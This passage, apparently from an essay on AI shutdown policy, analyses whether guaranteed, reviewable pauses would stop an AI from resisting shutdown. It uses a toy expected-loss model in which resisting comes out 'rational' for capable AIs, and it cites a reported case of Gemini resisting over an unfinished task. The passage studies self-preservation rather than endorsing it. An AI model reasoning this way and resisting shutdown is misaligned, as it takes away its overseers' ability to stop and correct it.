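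The game supports fair procedures for a different reason. An AI that cares about people has more reason to defer to decisions that reliably reflect what is good for them. A board that hears evidence and explains its decisions should be more reliable than a frightened operator, and the AI's representative could tell the board what the AI knows. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* finds that giving the human more information does not always make the AI more willing to defer.

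Alexander and Simon's own argument depends on the AI caring about itself, so it requires a different model. In one such model, the AI loses 100 units if it is deleted and 10 if it is put under a guaranteed, reviewable pause. An attempt to resist has a 30 percent chance of success. If the attempt fails, the AI is deleted when there is no guarantee, and paused for longer, losing 40 units, when there is one.

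Without the guarantee, an AI that accepts a shutdown is deleted and loses 100, while resisting has an expected loss of 0.7 × 100 = 70, so the AI should resist. With the guarantee, accepting means a loss of 10 and resisting an expected loss of 0.7 × 40 = 28, so it should accept. Alexander and Simon are right to this extent. But if the AI's chance of success rises to 80 percent, the expected loss from resisting falls to 0.2 × 40 = 8, and it should resist even with the guarantee. The guarantee therefore works least well on the most capable AIs, unless the penalty for failed resistance is much heavier than the pause itself.

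The AI would also have to believe the guarantee. A government can repeal a law or stop paying for storage, and a paused AI could do nothing about it. An AI that put the chance of eventual deletion at 20 percent would face an expected loss of 28 (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10) instead of 10, which in this example removes the advantage of accepting.

A guarantee of continued existence may not address what the AI minds losing, either. When Google DeepMind gave Gemini clear instructions, the threat of being wiped and replaced did not make it resist. A conflict with an unfinished task did make it resist when the instructions were unclear. Those models may not have believed the threat, and a future AI person might care much more about survival. But if an AI mainly wanted to finish its work, promising that someone else would finish it might secure its cooperation better than promising to wake it up later.
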